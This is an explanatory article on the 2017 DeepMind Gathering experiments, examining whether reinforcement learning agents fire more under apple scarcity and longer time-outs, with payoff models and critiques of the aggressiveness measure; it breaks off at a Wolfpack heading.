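# Do agents trained in social dilemmas become more aggressive when they can take costly actions?

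## What do "aggressive", "costly" and "capacity" mean in these experiments?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, computer programs ("agents") learn by trial and error in a world they share with other learners. Researchers use it to study, among other things, when self-interested agents cooperate and when they fight. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) reported that training produced aggressive policies when a game combined "a scarcity of resources with the possibility of costly action". Most of the words in that claim have a technical meaning, and "costly" means nearly the opposite of what an economist would expect.

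The claim is based on Gathering, a small video game in which two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed number of frames, N_apple, so apples are scarce when N_apple is large. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for N_tagged frames, the time-out length, but hits earn no points. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of beam shots an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in play.

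"Aggressive" refers to how often an agent fires, whether or not it hits and whatever its reason for firing. This is much narrower than "conflict" as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it, which covers any outcome in a game of mixed motives that could be better for someone at no one's expense. Two agents that fish a lake empty without ever firing are in conflict by that definition, but their aggressiveness is zero. An agent can also be aggressive without there being conflict. If it fires at its rival often enough to shut it out and then collects every apple the map can grow, it is highly aggressive, but the outcome isn't conflict because any apple given to the rival would have to come from the winner.

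### How the agents learn

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines reinforcement learning as learning to solve sequential decision problems through repeated interaction with an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what follows. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In Gathering, the observation is an image of the nearby part of the grid, and the agent has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still.

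The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. The 2017 agents used 0.99 by default, so an apple a hundred steps away still counted for about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9 it would count for almost nothing.

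This matters a lot for attacks, because firing earns no reward by itself. The agent can benefit only from the apples it collects later, while its rival is away. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the case of γ = 0, in which only the immediate reward counts. An agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to fire, however scarce the apples were, or to walk towards an apple more than one step away.

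Each agent in the 2017 experiments used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted total reward that will follow each possible action. Training repeatedly shifts each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the discount factor γ times the best estimate for the next step. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to discover the results of actions it would otherwise never try. The share of actions picked at random fell from 100% to 10% during training. At that final rate, with eight actions to choose from, an agent whose estimates never favoured the beam would still fire it on about one training step in eighty.

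Both agents learn at once, and neither has a model of the other's learning. In this setup, known as independent learning, each agent treats the other as part of its environment. If its rival gets better at shooting, the agent only finds that some situations lead to a time-out more often. Leibo and colleagues called this a kind of bounded rationality. Such an agent cannot work out that holding its fire might teach its rival to do the same.

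### What makes a game a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, choices that benefit each player individually leave the group worse off. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, uses the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two suspects both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both testify, each gets two years. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other gets three years. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve a year more than if both had stayed silent.

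The general form uses four letters. R is the reward when both cooperate and P the punishment when both defect. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma when all of these hold:

- R > P: both cooperating is better for a player than both defecting.
- R > S: both cooperating is better than cooperating alone.
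- 2R > T + S: both cooperating is better than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

In the 2017 paper's points version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. The first two conditions hold because R is more than both P and S. The third holds because 2R is 6 and T + S is 4, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2 points each per round, compared with 3 if both cooperated. Greed is present because T is more than R, and fear is present because P is more than S. Two other classic games each have only one of these motives.

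| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A positive number in either of the last two columns means that motive exists. Greed is a reason to strike a peaceful rival, while fear is a reason to strike only if the rival is going to strike too. Counting beam shots can't distinguish the two motives, which is one reason to calculate the payoffs as well.

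Recent papers still use these conditions but interpret them slightly differently. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) treats the third as a preference of the group and the others as preferences of the individual. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) covers players with different payoffs and requires the inequalities to hold for each player separately. This is the version to use when, for example, only one of two agents has a weapon.

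### Dilemmas that last many steps

Agents in Gathering step, turn and fire, and no single action is labelled "cooperate". Their behaviour looks peaceful or hostile only as a pattern over hundreds of steps, so Leibo and colleagues applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game played over many steps, together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. In a Markov game, the players' joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state.

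To check whether such a game is a dilemma, a researcher plays policies from both sets against each other in every combination. The average scores when two cooperating policies meet give R, those when two defecting policies meet give P, and the mixed pairings give S and T. These averages form a two-by-two table called the empirical payoff matrix. The game is a dilemma if the matrix satisfies the four conditions from at least some starting states. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the technique as restricting the players to a choice between fixed policies. The matrix doesn't show how hard each policy was to learn.

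Cooperation in such a game is a matter of degree, because an agent may fire almost never, occasionally, or at every chance. The 2017 definition therefore sets two thresholds on a measure such as aggressiveness. A policy cooperates if it falls below the lower threshold, defects if it falls above the upper one, and does neither if it falls in between. For Gathering itself, the researchers instead classified policies by their training conditions, treating those trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperators and those trained with scarce apples and long time-outs as defectors.

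Other researchers have distinguished cooperators from defectors in different ways. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), which has language models harvest a shared resource, counts a policy as cooperating if it aims at the sustainable harvest and as defecting if it takes more than that on average. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, altered the games. In one, they made some agents cooperators by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. In another, Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, they made some agents defectors by removing their ability to clean. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) gives a language model, GPT-6-Luna, different instructions for each role, telling cooperators that they care about the whole group and defectors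 that they should pursue their own interest.

A defector doesn't have to attack anybody in any of these three cases. It may just eat too much or leave the cleaning to others. In Gathering, defection and aggression coincide because the researchers defined defection as frequent firing. In a different game, a result about one is not necessarily a result about the other.

A two-by-two table can't represent games with more than two players, so Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others. Their conditions for a dilemma keep greed and fear but have no counterpart to 2R > T + S. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the same diagrams to confirm that the games in their test suite, *SocialJax*, are dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* gives a case of greed without fear.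 In its version of the cleaning game, a free-rider among cooperators earns more than a cooperator, but a lone cleaner among free-riders still earns more than it would if nobody cleaned, because then there would be no apples.

### What "capacity for costly action" can mean

In the simplest sense, "capacity" means that an agent has an attack available, here a beam. In the published Gathering runs, every agent had the beam, although the 2017 phrase "the possibility of costly action" suggests that some did not. The researchers varied the time-out length.

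Leibo and colleagues called the length of the time-out "conflict-cost", so "costly" in their sentence refers to the harm to the victim, the second possible meaning. A tagged agent loses whatever it would have collected during the time-out rather than a fixed number of points, so the harm is greater on a rich map than on a bare one. The attacker has the map to itself during that time, so a longer time-out makes an attack both more harmful to the victim and more useful to the attacker. Since neither agent's reward includes the other's losses, the harm can affect what an attacker learns only through that usefulness or through the danger of being hit in return. The finding that agents fired more when time-outs were longer therefore doesn't show that they valued doing damage for its own sake.

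A third meaning of "costly", and the ordinary one in behavioural economics, is that the attacker loses something by attacking. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, participants who had just played a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma could spend 1 to 5 cents to take 10 to 50 cents from their partner, and "costly punishment" there means costly to the punisher. Hughes and colleagues similarly gave their agents a beam that, when it hits, takes 50 points from its target and 1 point from its user. Firing the beam in Gathering loses the agent no points, but it uses up a step in which the agent could have walked towards an apple. That loss is significant when apples are plentiful and small when there is nothing to collect. A fine also differs from a time-out because its target stays on the map and keeps competing for apples.

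The fourth meaning concerns the agent's ability to learn. In the plain-language account, Leibo and colleagues use "capacity" for the ability to carry out complex strategies. In the experiments, capacity meant the size of the agent's network, which by default had two hidden layers of 32 units each. A larger network lets the agent learn a wider range of policies, but it adds no actions and doesn't make the beam stronger. Following a moving rival and hitting it twice is harder to learn than walking to apples. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack, a second game in which two agents hunt prey.

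### Scarcity, incentives or learning

How much the agents' aggression reveals about the game depends partly on what kind of agents they are. DeepMind's plain-language account compares them to the rational, self-interested actor of economic theory. If that comparison is right, what they learn shows what the game rewards. The research paper claims to model only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit", and those habits could come from the training procedure. That can happen in simpler settings. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) found that cooperation between two learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depended on their exploration and learning rates as well as on the weight they gave to future rewards.

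The discount factor is hard to classify. Albrecht and colleagues treat it as part of the goal that a designer sets, which would group it with the incentives, while the 2017 paper lists it among the agent's properties.

The later experiments are relevant to three explanations for why agents attack, and more than one may be true. The first, scarcity, is that there are too few apples for both agents. The second, incentives, is that attacking earns more under the rules, such as the length of a time-out or what an agent gives up to shoot. The third, training dynamics, is that the agents' random exploration, limited networks and failure to account for the other agent's learning lead them to aggressive policies even where peaceful ones would have worked as well or better.

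## Did agents attack more when an attack did more harm?

Agents attacked more when an attack did more harm, according to the measure that Leibo and colleagues used. They fired the beam more often when they were trained with longer time-outs or with scarcer apples. How much more they attacked is harder to say, because the measure may rise with the length of the time-out even when an agent's behaviour stays the same.

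### The game and the training

An episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps, and collected apples grow back in the same places on the grid. The researchers varied two settings, N_apple (the wait before an apple reappears) and N_tagged (the length of the time-out).

Each agent sees a colour image of the part of the grid in front of it, 16 squares deep and 21 wide. In its own image, the agent is always blue and its rival is always red. All eight actions are relative to the direction the agent is facing. Tagging a rival takes two accurate shots, but even an untrained agent sometimes manages it, because it chooses among the eight actions at random and one of them is a shot. These accidental tags give the agents their first experience of having the apples to themselves.

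The agent's deep Q-network takes in the image as 1,008 numbers. The policy depends only on the current image, so when no red square is in view, the agent can't distinguish a rival serving a time-out from one standing behind it.

The researchers measured aggressiveness after 40 million training steps. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* reported this as 40 million rounds of the game. Each round lasted 1,000 steps, so the correct figure is 40,000 rounds.

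### Varying the apples and the time-out

Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different combinations of N_apple and N_tagged and compared how often the agents fired afterwards. They plotted the firing rates, but the text doesn't give those rates or the values of N_apple and N_tagged they tried, so it supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size. The plot's caption labels N_apple "abundance", which is easy to misread because a larger N_apple means a longer wait and fewer apples.

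The paper describes the pattern in two ways that don't quite match. According to the caption, agents became aggressive where apples were scarce and time-outs were long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful and time-outs were short. According to the main text, policies were highly aggressive when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. An environment with scarce apples and short time-outs fits both of the main text's descriptions, as does one with plentiful apples and long time-outs.

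If scarcity alone were enough to cause aggression, shortening the time-out would do little to calm the agents, and if long time-outs alone were enough, agents would attack even with plenty to eat. The caption's version, in which aggression needs both, is more plausible at the extremes. With a time-out of zero steps, tagging would gain the attacker nothing, however scarce the apples. When apples come back faster than one agent can collect them, Leibo and colleagues say there is no motivation to attack, because a lone agent couldn't eat any more than it already does. Between those extremes, it is unclear from the written account how far one factor can make up for the other.

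Nor did the victim's loss move in the same direction in both parts of the experiment. Suppose that an agent left in peace collects an apple every 10 steps on a rich map and every 50 steps on a poor one. These rates are invented, but they show how the loss works:

| Time-out | Apples lost on the rich map | Apples lost on the poor map |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 2 |

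Agents fired more when a longer time-out made each successful attack more harmful. They also fired more when apples were scarcer, even though each attack then did less harm, at least when harm is counted in apples. So the answer is "yes" only for the time-out. Measuring harm as a share of what the victim could have earned during the time-out doesn't change this, because the victim may lose all of it whether that is two apples on a poor map or ten on a rich one. The size of the victim's loss therefore can't explain both results.

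The differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more, so agents rarely learned to attack and later learned to hold their fire. All the agents began by acting at random, so the early split suggests that the rules of the game shaped behaviour from the start, though random differences between training runs could also produce a split.

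An agent that acts entirely at random fires on one step in eight, but by the end of training random actions produce a shot on only about one step in eighty. If the researchers had counted random shots throughout training, the firing rate of any agent that never learned to attack should have dropped by about nine-tenths, but they report that learning almost never lowered the rate. They may have switched off random actions when measuring, or they may not have regarded the planned decline in randomness as learning, but the paper doesn't say.

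### What the aggressiveness score counts

Dividing the number of shots by the time both agents were in play keeps the length of the time-out from distorting the measure of aggression. An agent might need 10 steps and two shots to tag its rival each time the rival comes back. If the time-out is 25 steps, it can do this about 28 times in an episode, firing 56 shots. If the time-out is 90 steps, it can do it only 10 times, firing 20 shots. A count of shots would make the agent look much less aggressive with the longer time-out, although it attacks at every opportunity in both cases. The agent shares about 280 steps with its rival when the time-out is 25 steps and 100 when it is 90, so dividing by shared time gives a score of 0.2 in both cases.

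The correction works only if the shots and steps are counted over the same period. The paper says the researchers counted beam actions "during a time horizon" and divided them by the time when both agents were playing. Read literally, this description includes shots fired while the rival was out of the game, although the researchers may have excluded them without mentioning it.

If they did include them, a longer time-out would raise the score by arithmetic alone. Take an agent that fires once every 50 steps, regardless of where its rival is, and that stays in play for the whole episode:

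| | Short time-outs | Long time-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with both agents in play | 800 | 300 |
| Shots in the whole episode | 20 | 20 |
| Shots while both agents are in play | 16 | 6 |
| Score if every shot counts | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| Score if only shots in shared time count | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The agent behaves identically in both columns, but if every shot counts, its score is still more than two and a half times as high with long time-outs. The researchers reported an effect in the same direction.

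Agents could easily have fired while alone. They had no memory, so an agent couldn't remember that it had just tagged its rival and stop firing. A frame from the game printed in the paper shows one agent pointing its beam at the place where apples reappear while the other approaches. An agent that had learned to cover that spot might well keep firing at it after the rival had gone.

This error could exaggerate a difference only where some tagging was already happening. If neither agent ever tagged the other, they would share all 1,000 steps whatever the time-out length, and the score would be correct. But a single accidental tagging with a 500-step time-out could halve the shared time and double the score of an agent that fired at a constant rate throughout.

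This problem affects the scarcity finding less, because the researchers could compare rich and poor maps with the same time-out. But an agent on a bare map may fire at empty squares because it has little else to do, and those shots still count towards its aggression score. In its plain-language account of the work, DeepMind says that scarcity led to more "tagging", but the researchers measured how often agents fired, whether or not they hit anyone.

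The extra shots were probably not all idle, since Leibo and colleagues observed that two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other. But the score can't show what share of the increase came from attacks on a rival. Counting successful taggings per shared step would have helped, as would counting only the shots fired with the rival in view. Agents could also have been trained with a harmless beam, by setting the time-out to zero. If those agents also fired more when apples were scarce, that increase would measure idle firing and could be subtracted from the main result. No such check appears in the paper's text.

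*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a related apple-harvesting game in which beam use is somewhat easier to interpret. One hit removes a player for 50 steps. After firing, a player can't fire again during a four-step cooldown. This limits the number of shots, so an agent with nothing else to do can't fire an enormous number of times, although it can still fire at nobody.

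### How far the result can be trusted

Two training runs with identical settings can end differently, because the networks start with random values and the agents explore at random. Researchers can separate the effect of a longer time-out from this variation by training several pairs of agents under each setting and reporting how much the pairs differ. Leibo and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated the training for each combination of N_apple and N_tagged, and they report no error bars or statistical tests for the comparison in their text.

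A steady trend across many settings would still be some evidence, since each setting needs its own training run and chance alone would be unlikely to put the results in order. The finding about scarcity has further support, because agents with small networks and agents with large ones both fired more as apples became scarcer. The graphs of that comparison, according to their caption, show only apple scarcity on the horizontal axis for Gathering, so they don't provide a similar check on the finding about the time-out.

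Several later studies used only one time-out length, so they can't show whether agents would attack less if the time-out were shorter. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) reused the two-agent game with a time-out of 20 frames. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has a version in which apples and tagged agents both take 25 steps to return. The paper describes aggression as wasting time and reducing the group's total welfare, which is compatible with the 2017 result.

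An important strength of the 2017 experiment is that the researchers set the apple supply and the time-out length themselves, so if the differences in firing are larger than the variation between runs, they are effects of those settings. In a survey of real conflicts, aggressive groups might have sought out poor areas or made them poor. The agents in Gathering couldn't choose their maps, and apples return on a fixed timer regardless of fighting or overharvesting.

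The experiment can't show the effect of being able to attack, since every agent had the beam. Agents with a weak beam are a poor substitute for agents without one, because even a short time-out gives an agent some reason to fire and some reason to avoid its rival. An agent without a beam can only compete by reaching the apples first. A direct test needs a version of the game without the beam. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) included such a version a few months later, in a game where overharvesting slows the growth of new apples.

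## When does attacking pay?

An agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival when it collects more extra apples during the time-out than it gives up while aiming. In their plain-language account, Leibo and colleagues similarly explain that when apples are scarce, an agent may do better by tagging its rival and having some time alone with the remaining apples. Calculating these gains and losses shows why a longer time-out should encourage attacks on some maps and make no difference on others.

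### A model of one attack

The following model is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Suppose apples appear at a rate of L per step, and one agent can collect at most h per step. Two agents in play split the supply evenly, and any apples they can't collect go to waste. To tag its rival, an agent has to stop collecting for c steps while it turns, aims and fires. The rival then stays out for N steps. Writing min(a, b) for the smaller of two numbers:

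gain = N × [min(h, L) − min(h, L/2)]

cost = c × min(h, L/2)

The term in square brackets is the difference between what the attacker collects per step alone and when sharing. Let h be 0.5, so an agent needs two steps per apple, and let aiming take 5 steps. The time-out is 25 steps, as in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

| Apples per step (L) | Collected alone, per step | Collected when sharing, per step | Gain | Cost | Net |
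|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

At L = 1.0, there are enough apples for both agents to collect at full speed, so an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, however long the time-out lasts. At L = 0.4, raising the time-out from 25 steps to 100 raises the attacker's gain from 5 apples to 20, while the attacker still gives up 1 apple to attack.

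Scarcity therefore determines whether an attacker gains anything from each step of its rival's absence, and the time-out determines how many such steps it gets. This supports the interpretation of the 2017 results that aggression needs both. In the model, though, more of one can partly make up for less of the other. An attack breaks even with a time-out of 20 steps at L = 0.8 and 45 steps at L = 0.9.

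Below L = 0.5, a single agent can collect everything that grows, and further scarcity no longer makes attacking more attractive. For example, halving the supply from 0.4 to 0.2 halves both what an agent gains and what it loses by attacking. Under this model, aggression should rise as apples go from plentiful to scarce and then level off.

The attacker's profit is also a poor measure of the harm done. At L = 0.8, the victim loses 10 apples and the attacker nets 0.5. At L = 0.4, the victim loses 5 and the attacker nets 4.

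### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is probably idle time. At L = 0.4, an agent that shares the map collects 0.2 apples per step but could collect 0.5, so it is idle on about three steps in five. If it aims during those steps, it gives up almost no apples by shooting. At L = 1.0 it has no idle steps, so it gives up as many apples as the model assumes. The model therefore overstates how much an agent loses by attacking on poor maps, which may be one reason why real agents keep firing more as apples get scarcer. In the apple game of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a player that tags likewise loses only what it could have earned by doing something else, because tagging carries no penalty.

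If only half of its attempts succeed, an agent loses twice as many apples to aiming for each successful tag. At L = 0.4 the loss rises from 1 apple to 2, still well below the gain of 5. At L = 0.8 it rises from 2 apples to 4, and attacking no longer leaves the agent better off.

The model also leaves out retaliation. If the victim returns and tags its attacker, the attacker loses 25 steps of collecting, worth 5 apples at L = 0.4, which turns a net gain of 4 apples into a net loss of 1. This loss is a reason not to attack only if the rival would not have fired otherwise. An agent without memory, like those of 2017, can't retaliate for an earlier tagging, and an aggressive one might have fired even if it hadn't been attacked.

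### The effect of patience

An attacker pays first and benefits later, so the discount factor matters. In the model, the cost falls on the first 5 steps and the gain arrives over the next 25. An apple t steps away is worth γᵗ of an apple now, which at L = 0.8 gives:

cost = 0.4 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁴)

gain = 0.1 × (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁹)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain from attacking is about 2.11 and the loss is 1.96, so attacking is slightly worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is 0.55 and the loss is 1.64. Even removing the rival permanently would raise that gain to only 0.59, because later rewards count for so little at this discount factor.

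At a supply of L = 0.4, both the patient and the impatient agent gain more from attacking than they lose. The patient agent gains 4.23 and loses 0.98, while the impatient one gains 1.10 and loses 0.82. Attacking stops being worthwhile at this supply only when the discount factor falls below about 0.87. At L = 1.0, attacking brings no later gain, so the discount factor makes no difference.

Leibo and colleagues similarly found that agents with a higher discount factor learned to attack more readily. They thought this was probably because attacking brings only a delayed reward. Where apples were very abundant, even these more patient agents didn't learn to attack.

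That explanation can't be complete, because agents with a higher discount factor also defected more in Wolfpack, the 2017 hunting game. Defecting there means hunting alone, which can bring a reward without anyone first sitting through a time-out. The discount factor may also affect behaviour in some other way, for example by changing how training goes.

Caring about the future led to more fighting in Gathering because agents gained from having the map to themselves, and the standard argument for cooperation in repeated games didn't apply to them. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains that repetition can support cooperation if players can enforce it through punishment. A player who expects to meet the same partner again then has something to lose by defecting. But this requires strategies that depend on what the partner did earlier,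 which agents without memory can't use.

Economists have found a similar effect in people. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) study adversaries who can't make binding agreements about arms and whose later positions depend greatly on whether they fight or settle. Their theory predicts more open conflict as the future becomes more important, and their laboratory experiment supported this prediction. In both settings, fighting now improves a player's later position, although in Gathering the advantage lasts only until the rival returns.

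### How the researchers built the payoff matrix

The model takes a peaceful rival for granted. To find out what attacking earns against different kinds of rival, Leibo and colleagues played trained policies against each other:

1. They sorted the trained policies into cooperators and defectors by their training conditions.
2. For each of the two players, they drew one policy at random from each group.
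3. They matched these policies against each other in Gathering, for one episode at a time, and entered the scores in the matrix as R, T, S and P.
4. They repeated the draws and the matches until the averages in the matrix settled.

They did this for each combination of apple supply and time-out length, so Gathering has many payoff matrices. Some weren't social dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation earned no more than mutual defection or because neither greed nor fear was present. Greed here is the temptation to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples, and fear is the danger of being removed by an aggressive one. Both are differences between average scores and imply nothing about what goes on inside an agent. Most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which combine greed and fear.

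The fear motive is less obvious. An agent facing an aggressive opponent does better by attacking back than by putting up with the attacks, and the researchers attribute this to turn-taking. Two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

The illustrative model gives the same result if an attacker strikes whenever its rival is in play and two attackers take turns. Here are the apples each agent would collect over 60 steps, enough for two complete attacks, with the same settings as before and no discounting:

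| Apples per step (L) | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 25 | 4 | 12.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 12.5 | −5 | 7.5 |

The first two rows are Prisoner's Dilemmas. The third is a Stag Hunt, because fear is still a motive to attack but greed is not. An agent on a rich map has no reason to shoot first, but if its rival keeps shooting, a peaceful agent spends 50 of the 60 steps out of the game and would do better to shoot back. The 2017 agents fired less on rich maps, perhaps because their rivals rarely managed to tag them early in training.

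Fear also depends on the two attackers taking turns. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a failure in a variant of Gathering in which agents kept each other locked out and neither earned anything. If P were zero in the first row of the table, fear would be −2 and the game would be Chicken, in which the best reply to an aggressive rival is to stay peaceful. Small details, such as where a tagged agent reappears or how quickly it can fire, could therefore change which dilemma the agents face.

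### Policies from different environments

The cooperators learned on rich maps with short time-outs, and the defectors learned on poor maps with long ones. This choice of groups is open to objection because, when the two met, at least one of them was playing under conditions it hadn't trained for.

The groups may differ in more than aggression. For instance, a policy trained on a map where apples are scarce may have learned to wait where they reappear, while one trained where apples are plentiful may have learned to keep moving. If waiting works better in the environment used for the match, part of the defector's higher score will come from better harvesting, but it would appear in the matrix as a reward for attacking.

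The cooperators had also trained with partners that seldom fired, so they may never have learned to dodge. If so, they would be easy to hit, making the estimate of T too high and the estimate of S too low. These errors exaggerate greed and fear respectively, which pushes the matrix towards a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This objection doesn't invalidate the claim that Gathering is a sequential social dilemma. The definition only requires two sets of policies whose scores satisfy the inequalities, regardless of where the policies came from. The result wasn't circular either, since the researchers sorted the policies by training conditions and the scores could have come out differently. But the objection does weaken the inference that agents trained in Gathering attacked because of the matrix's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. An agent learning on a poor map trained against a rival learning on the same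 map, and never met a cooperator from a rich one.

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* avoids the mismatch by training both groups in the same environment with different rewards. Defectors were rewarded only for their own apples, while cooperators were also rewarded half as much for each apple their rival collected. Blends of the two policies, in varying proportions, then played each other. The paper reports that in Gathering, as in its other test game, both agents earned less when both became less cooperative, but each could earn more by becoming less cooperative while its rival stayed the same.

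So the dilemma doesn't depend on taking policies from different maps. But the experiment used only one apple supply (a 40-frame wait) and one time-out length, so it can't confirm that the dilemma appears and disappears where the 2017 matrices suggest. Its cooperators had also trained with other cooperators and may have been easy targets too. A more demanding test would be to train a new agent in the same environment against a fixed peaceful policy that had learned to dodge, and see whether the new agent learned to fire.

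### How much reward agents would have to share

Dilemmas of the same type can differ in how strongly they tempt players to defect. Willis and colleagues measure this temptation with reward exchange, an agreement in which every player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The game's self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is still each player's best choice, whatever the others do. A lower level means that players must give away more of their reward to remove the temptation.

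In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the level is 3/4. If each player keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4s, because the cooperator earns nothing to share. Mutual cooperation gives 3 whatever s is, so the two payoffs are equal when s is 3/4. The level is 2/3 in both Chicken and Stag Hunt. With two players it can't fall below 1/2, where each player values the other's reward as much as its own.

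Applying this measure to the illustrative table separates the two motives. To keep an agent from attacking a peaceful rival, the players would have to exchange about 44% of their rewards at L = 0.4, but only about 5% at L = 0.8 and nothing at L = 1.0. To keep it from attacking an aggressive rival, they would have to exchange around 40% at all three values of L.

The temptation to strike first is so hard to remove at L = 0.4 because attacking barely reduces the joint harvest. Together, the two agents collect 24 apples over 60 steps when neither attacks, and 22 when one attacks the other. The attack mostly moves apples from one agent to the other, so an agent has to care about its rival nearly as much as about itself before it prefers not to attack. At L = 0.8, the same behaviour cuts the joint harvest from 48 apples to 29.

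Real games need a different method, since nobody can list every policy. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* starts with agents that have learned to pursue only their own reward and gradually makes them share more, until the group's total reward is statistically no worse than the best measured. The paper applies the method to three games:

- **Commons Harvest**, where seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, has a level between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29 an agent values an apple collected by any one of the others at about two-fifths of its own.
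- **Clean Up**, a seven-agent version of the cleaning game, has a level between 0.25 and 0.29. At 0.25 the other agent's apple counts for half.
- **Externality Mushrooms**, where five agents choose between mushrooms that reward themselves and mushrooms that reward others, turned out not to be a social dilemma under the paper's definition. Sharing rewards didn't help.

Agents' behaviour does not always show which actions would earn them the most reward. In the mushroom game, agents trained from scratch ate almost only the selfish mushrooms, although they would have earned more for themselves by eating the ones that benefit everyone. Eating those makes more of the same kind grow, but the benefit arrives many steps later and the agents failed to discover it. Agents did discover it when training began with one player and added the others gradually.

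Gathering wasn't among the three games, and the paper leaves the effect of greater scarcity to future work. Some evidence comes from the opposite extreme, where every agent works for the average reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, language models wrote programs for a ten-agent version of Gathering. They were told to maximise the reward per agent when all ten ran the same code, so an agent that tagged a rival was taking apples from a copy of itself. When the models also saw scores for equality and peace, they produced a program that divided the map into territories and never fired. A program written without those scores still chased and shot at rivals.

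The benefit of not fighting is hard to isolate because the two programs also divided the map differently. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs collected 4.59 apples per step with the extra scores and 4.58 without them. A simple program that never fired and always walked to the nearest apple collected 1.29, so a group with no reason to fight may still lose most of its harvest because its members get in each other's way.

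## Do agents with larger networks attack more?

Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering, but in Wolfpack, the other game in the 2017 paper, they cooperated more. Enlarging a network doesn't change the supply of apples, the value of an apple or the length of the time-out, so the extra firing in Gathering must come from what the agents learn.

In this experiment, Leibo and colleagues altered the agents as well as the games. Psychologists have linked people's willingness to cooperate to factors such as trust, emotion and concern for future consequences. The 2017 agents had no direct equivalents, but the researchers could change each agent's discount factor (a higher one led to more defection), the amount of experience it stored, and the number of units in its network.

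The paper compares two network sizes, but its text gives only the default, two hidden layers of 32 units each, so it is unclear how much larger the other network was. The default network has about 33,600 adjustable numbers, and about 96% of them connect the image to the first hidden layer. Any information the agent uses from the 336 squares in its view has to pass through that layer's 32 units. A larger layer can carry more information at once, for example about both the apples and the rival.

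### Hunting in Wolfpack

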